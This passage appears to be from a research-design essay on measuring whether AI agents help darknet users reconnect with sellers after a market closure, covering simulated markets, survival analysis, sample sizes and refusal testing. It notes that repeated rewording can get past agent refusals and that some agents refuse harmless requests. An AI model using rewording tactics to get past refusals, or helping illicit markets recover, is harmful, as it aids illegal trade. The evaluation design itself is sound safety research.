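A simple identity check would stand in for a PGP signature. In some versions of the test, the seller would have quit, so the correct answer would be that there is nobody to find. Researchers would need these versions to tell whether an agent names somebody even when it has no good match.

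The experiment should release information gradually, because after a real closure people also have to wait for news. If every page were online from the start, the experiment would mostly measure reading speed. If the seller's announcement appears after 40 minutes, no tool can find it sooner, but a person who checks the forum every half hour may see it up to 30 minutes late. An agent that checks constantly could save that time.

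Each volunteer should have a private copy of this web, with scripted forum users, so that one person's discovery can't help another and each volunteer counts as a separate observation. However, this design can't show whether agents send everyone to the same market.

The researchers know which shop is genuine, so they can score every payment automatically. Tests on live websites usually need a judge, which can make serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents had completed 153 tasks and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. For GPT-5.4, the verdicts matched on 130 tasks, or 85%. But the model passed 10 tasks and the reviewers passed 13, and because they disagreed on 23, they can't have passed any of the same tasks.

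### Three groups to compare

The researchers would randomly assign volunteers to ordinary search or to ordinary search plus an agent. Both groups would have the same search engine, forum and directories. The difference between the two groups' results would be the agent's uplift. In a third set of runs, the agent would work alone from fixed instructions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made similar comparisons using biology tasks that people can do at a computer. It reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. It describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Novices with access often came close to or outperformed the models working alone.

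If an agent did better in the marketplace alone than with a person, that would suggest people were overruling its correct answers. If it did worse alone, people were probably catching its mistakes. Runs without people are easy to repeat, but even a thousand runs of one agent would show only how that agent performs, so the researchers should test several agents, including at least one open-weight model.

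### Testing refusals separately

Agents have little reason to refuse to look for a missing potter, so the search test would mainly measure their ability. Some agents refuse even harmless requests on live websites, so the test would count any refusal as a failure.

A second test would measure refusals. Researchers would give each agent written requests about a closed illegal market and record whether it agreed to help. The requests would range from a journalist's question to a buyer's explicit request for a seller. The agents would have no search tools, so nobody would have to search for or display illegal goods.

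This test should allow repeated attempts. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of refusing each new wording of a request, about 33% of users would still have no help after five attempts. One person's real attempts are less independent, so the share would probably be higher, but it could still be well below 80%. The test would also miss agents that start the task but stop because of what they find on a page.

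### Three outcomes

A volunteer's search can end with a payment to the right seller, a payment to the wrong one, or no payment by the deadline. The main outcomes are the time to a correct reconnection, the share of volunteers who reconnect and the share who pay an impostor. An invented result for 100 volunteers per group shows why all three are necessary:

| Result after three hours | Ordinary search | With an agent |
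|---|---|---|
| Paid the right seller | 55 | 70 |
| Paid an impostor | 10 | 25 |
| Still searching | 35 | 5 |

The agent helped more people reconnect, but it also led more people to an impostor. Among those who paid anyone, the share who paid an impostor rose from 15% to 26%. A study that reported only search times would make the agent look like a clear improvement.

### Measuring time when some people never finish

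The average time among people who succeed can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 volunteers using ordinary search find the seller, in an average of 60 minutes. With an agent, 80 succeed. The 50 who would have succeeded anyway now take an average of 46 minutes, and the 30 who would have failed take an average of 110. The overall average rises to 70 minutes, so the agent appears to slow people down even though it helped all 80.

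Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this by including people who haven't finished. If a volunteer is still searching after three hours, the researchers know only that the full search would take longer than that. Statisticians call such a time censored. The researchers count the volunteer as still searching for the whole three hours and don't invent a finishing time.

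The method compares the two groups' hazards. The hazard is roughly the chance that someone still searching will succeed in the next minute, and the hazard ratio is the agent group's hazard divided by the ordinary search group's. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, someone still searching with an agent is twice as likely to succeed in the next minute as someone still using ordinary search. If the ratio stays at 2 and half of the ordinary search group is still looking after an hour, 0.5², or 25%, of the agent group will still be looking.

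A hazard ratio of 2 halves the average search time only if the chance of success per minute stays the same. The ratio may also change during the search, for example if an agent finds everything useful in the first ten minutes and adds nothing later. Researchers should therefore also report the average time spent searching up to the three-hour deadline, counting three hours for everyone who hasn't found the seller by then.

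Volunteers who pay an impostor should be counted separately. Reporting the share of each group that has reached each outcome by each minute is safer than treating these volunteers' times as censored. Censoring would assume that they would otherwise have found the seller at the same rate as everyone else, but they may have been less careful from the start.

### How many reconnections the experiment needs

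A standard formula, known as Schoenfeld's, gives the number of successes needed to compare two groups:

- d = (z₁ + z₂)² / [p(1 − p)(ln HR)²]

The symbols mean:

- **d:** the number of correct reconnections needed in both groups together.
- **z₁:** 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, which allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.
- **z₂:** 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.
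- **p:** the share of volunteers in the agent group, or 0.5 if the groups are equal.
- **HR:** the hazard ratio the study should be able to detect, with ln as the natural logarithm.

For a hazard ratio of 2, the top of the formula is about 7.85 and the bottom is 0.25 × 0.48, or 0.12. The result is 65.4, which rounds up to 66 reconnections. Smaller effects need many more:

| Hazard ratio | Reconnections needed | Volunteers needed if 60% reconnect |
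|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 319 |
| 1.25 | 631 | 1,052 |

Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving each of them several searches, but one person's results tend to be similar. With four searches each and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the usual correction for this similarity multiplies the required number of reconnections by 1.9. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 would then take about 363 reconnections, which 152 volunteers could provide at the same 60% success rate.

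Testing how sellers recover would be more expensive. Researchers could run a market like the one Gallo and colleagues built, close it halfway through, and let the sellers reopen elsewhere without their ratings. They would then count the rounds until total sales returned to their earlier level. Each seven-person market would count as one observation, so detecting a hazard ratio of 2 would take at least 66 markets, or 462 people. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take at least 1,337 people.

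### Lessons from a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for such an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and 128 participants attended at least 35 of them.

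Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the main sequence of three tasks. On the first task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting time only up to the deadline, and this difference was significant. Measuring time can therefore reveal an effect that success rates leave in doubt. Because participants were working on several tasks at once, the six days reflect their overall progress as well as their speed on this task.

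The trial also shows that if a task is too hard, too few people succeed to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the main sequence, but only nine people completed it. By Schoenfeld's formula, nine successes give 80% power only if the hazard ratio is about 6.5 or more. A small pilot of the marketplace should therefore check that at least half of the ordinary searchers can find the seller in time.

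Recording intermediate steps helps when few people finish the task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the marketplace, these steps could include opening the right market, finding the genuine shop and checking the seller's identity.

The comparison group must also work without AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Supervised sessions on a private web would make such use harder.

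AI help more than tripled novices' accuracy on the computer-based biology tasks in one study but had no clear effect on completing the main laboratory sequence in the other. The studies differed in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to estimate recovery times from an agent's scores on search questions.

### From search times to recovery times

A simulation could use the experiment's results to estimate how agents would affect recovery time after real closures. It would give each simulated user a search time based on the experiment, add the time needed for the other stages of recovery, and let the user trade once every stage was complete. The researchers would first run it without agents and adjust it until it matched some of the 24 closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues measured. They would check it against the remaining closures, then run it again with agents.

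The hazard ratio (HR) from an experiment might also apply after a real closure, even though minutes in the experiment don't correspond to days after the closure. If the chance of success stays constant over time, the hazard ratio can replace k in the earlier formula for time saved, so the days saved are the days spent searching × (1 − 1/HR).

An experiment that found a hazard ratio of 1.5 from 191 reconnections would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.13 to 1.99. If real users spend three to six days searching, the saving could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 days. How much this matters depends on the rest of the recovery:

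| | Smallest saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Days saved | 0.3 | 3 |
| Share of recovery if ratings take another 90 days | 0.4% | 3% |
| Share of recovery if buyers accept old ratings within 6 days | 4% | 25% |

A larger experiment would narrow only part of this range. Even if researchers knew the hazard ratio was exactly 1.5, the agent could still shorten recovery time by anywhere from 1% to 17%. The remaining uncertainty comes from how long real users search and how well reputations carry over.

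Matching a simulation to past closures wouldn't show how much of the recovery time was spent searching, either. A simulation with two days of searching and four of deliberate waiting may fit the payment records as well as one with four days of searching and two of waiting. The researchers should keep every version that fits and report the full range of results.

### Comparing real closures before and after agents

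Evaluators could instead compare recoveries from before and after capable agents appeared. This avoids the artificial setting, but there are few closures to compare. ElBahrawy and colleagues counted nine police raids in data that end in July 2019, years before such agents existed.

If similar data existed for Archetyp, its recovery might be faster than all nine earlier ones. Without an underlying change, each of the ten recoveries would be equally likely to be the fastest, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. If three recent recoveries were all faster than the nine earlier ones, chance would be a poor explanation, because that would happen by chance only one time in 220.

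A faster recovery would not show that agents were the cause. Markets have become smaller and shorter-lived, users have had more practice at moving between markets, and police have tried new tactics, such as secretly running the Hansa market. Total trade was already falling from late 2018 in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data. There is also no clear date when agents arrived, because they improved gradually and people started using them at different times.

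Hidden payments could also distort the comparison. A buyer who switches from Bitcoin to a currency designed to conceal payments disappears from the ledger and appears to have quit. If more buyers switch now than in 2017, recent recoveries would look slower than they were, which could hide a real effect of AI.

### Data that companies and police could provide

Several organisations hold records that could make both the simulation and the comparison of closures more reliable.

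| Source | Useful data | What the data could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Daily counts of requests to find a closed market's sellers or successors, and the share refused | Whether people turn to agents after a closure | No data on open-weight models that people run themselves |
| Police | Dates of AI searches on seized devices, and of first logins and orders on seized servers | How long vendors searched, waited and rebuilt sales | Only people and markets that police have caught |
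| Blockchain firms | Dates of users' first payments on new markets since 2019, by the same definitions as before | Whether buyers and vendors now return sooner | No record of searching, and gaps where currencies hide payments |

The police data might help most, because they could show how long real vendors spend on each stage. Dated search histories and sales records from even 50 vendors would be better than the guesses a simulation now relies on.

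AI providers' request counts would be hard to interpret alone. A rise in requests followed by a rise in payments would be consistent with agents helping, but news coverage could have caused the rise in requests, and forum posts could have caused the rise in payments. Providers could share daily totals of requests without releasing anyone's conversations.

### What volunteers cannot reproduce

As Sebagh recognises, volunteers don't fear arrest, and the sums at stake are small compared with real trade. Researchers could imitate some of the danger by adding trap markets that take all of a volunteer's earnings, but losing an afternoon's pay is less frightening than prison. Fear makes real users wait, so the experiment would probably overstate how much recovery time an agent could save.

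Other features of the test would also make the agent look more helpful. An agent could open every page on the private web, whereas ordinary search tools can't reach most darknet pages. New volunteers might also be slower with ordinary search than darknet users who have been through several closures. The researchers could reduce the effect of this inexperience by putting each volunteer through two closures and using the second as the main result.

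The experiment could also understate the effect, because a determined vendor might practise with an agent for months. Everyone in the laboratory trial received four hours of AI training. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more succeeded more often at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against a benefit from practice, since people who are struggling may use the models more.

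### Safeguards and thresholds

Volunteers should give informed consent and receive fair pay, and an independent ethics board should approve the plan. Because the test includes impostors, the researchers should tell volunteers beforehand that some sellers are dishonest, but not which ones. Participants in Sebagh's pilot were similarly told how often the computer would tamper with ratings or deliveries. A warning makes people more careful, but darknet users also expect fraud.

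Publishing a detailed account of the best search methods could help illicit supply networks. For Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of biosecurity and national security experts assessed such risks and authorised publication. A similar board could approve releasing overall times and error rates while keeping the most effective instructions private.

The tasks should also stay private, because later models might learn the answers from public pages in training and appear better at searching than they are. Using new names, shops and forum posts in each round of testing would reduce this problem, and keeping some tasks unused would allow a fair comparison with future agents. If researchers later wanted to use live, legal websites, they could block the final submission, as Zhang and colleagues did with a system that stopped it in all 153 human trial runs.

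Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish their main outcome, their analysis and the results that would count as a meaningful effect. For example, they could decide that:

- an agent meaningfully speeds reconnection if the whole 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio is above 1.25
- it has no meaningful effect on speed if the whole interval is below 1.25
- any other result is inconclusive

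Evaluators should set a separate limit in advance on the share of volunteers who pay an impostor, so that a faster agent can't pass the evaluation by making people careless.

These thresholds affect how many reconnections the study needs. If the estimated ratio were exactly 1, 191 reconnections would give an interval of about 0.75 to 1.33, which is inconclusive, while 631 would give about 0.86 to 1.17, which is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful increase in speed. If the true ratio were 1.5, showing with 80% power that it is above 1.25 would take about 945 reconnections, five times as many as showing that it is above 1.

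Researchers may still have to change a threshold for practical reasons. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported it.
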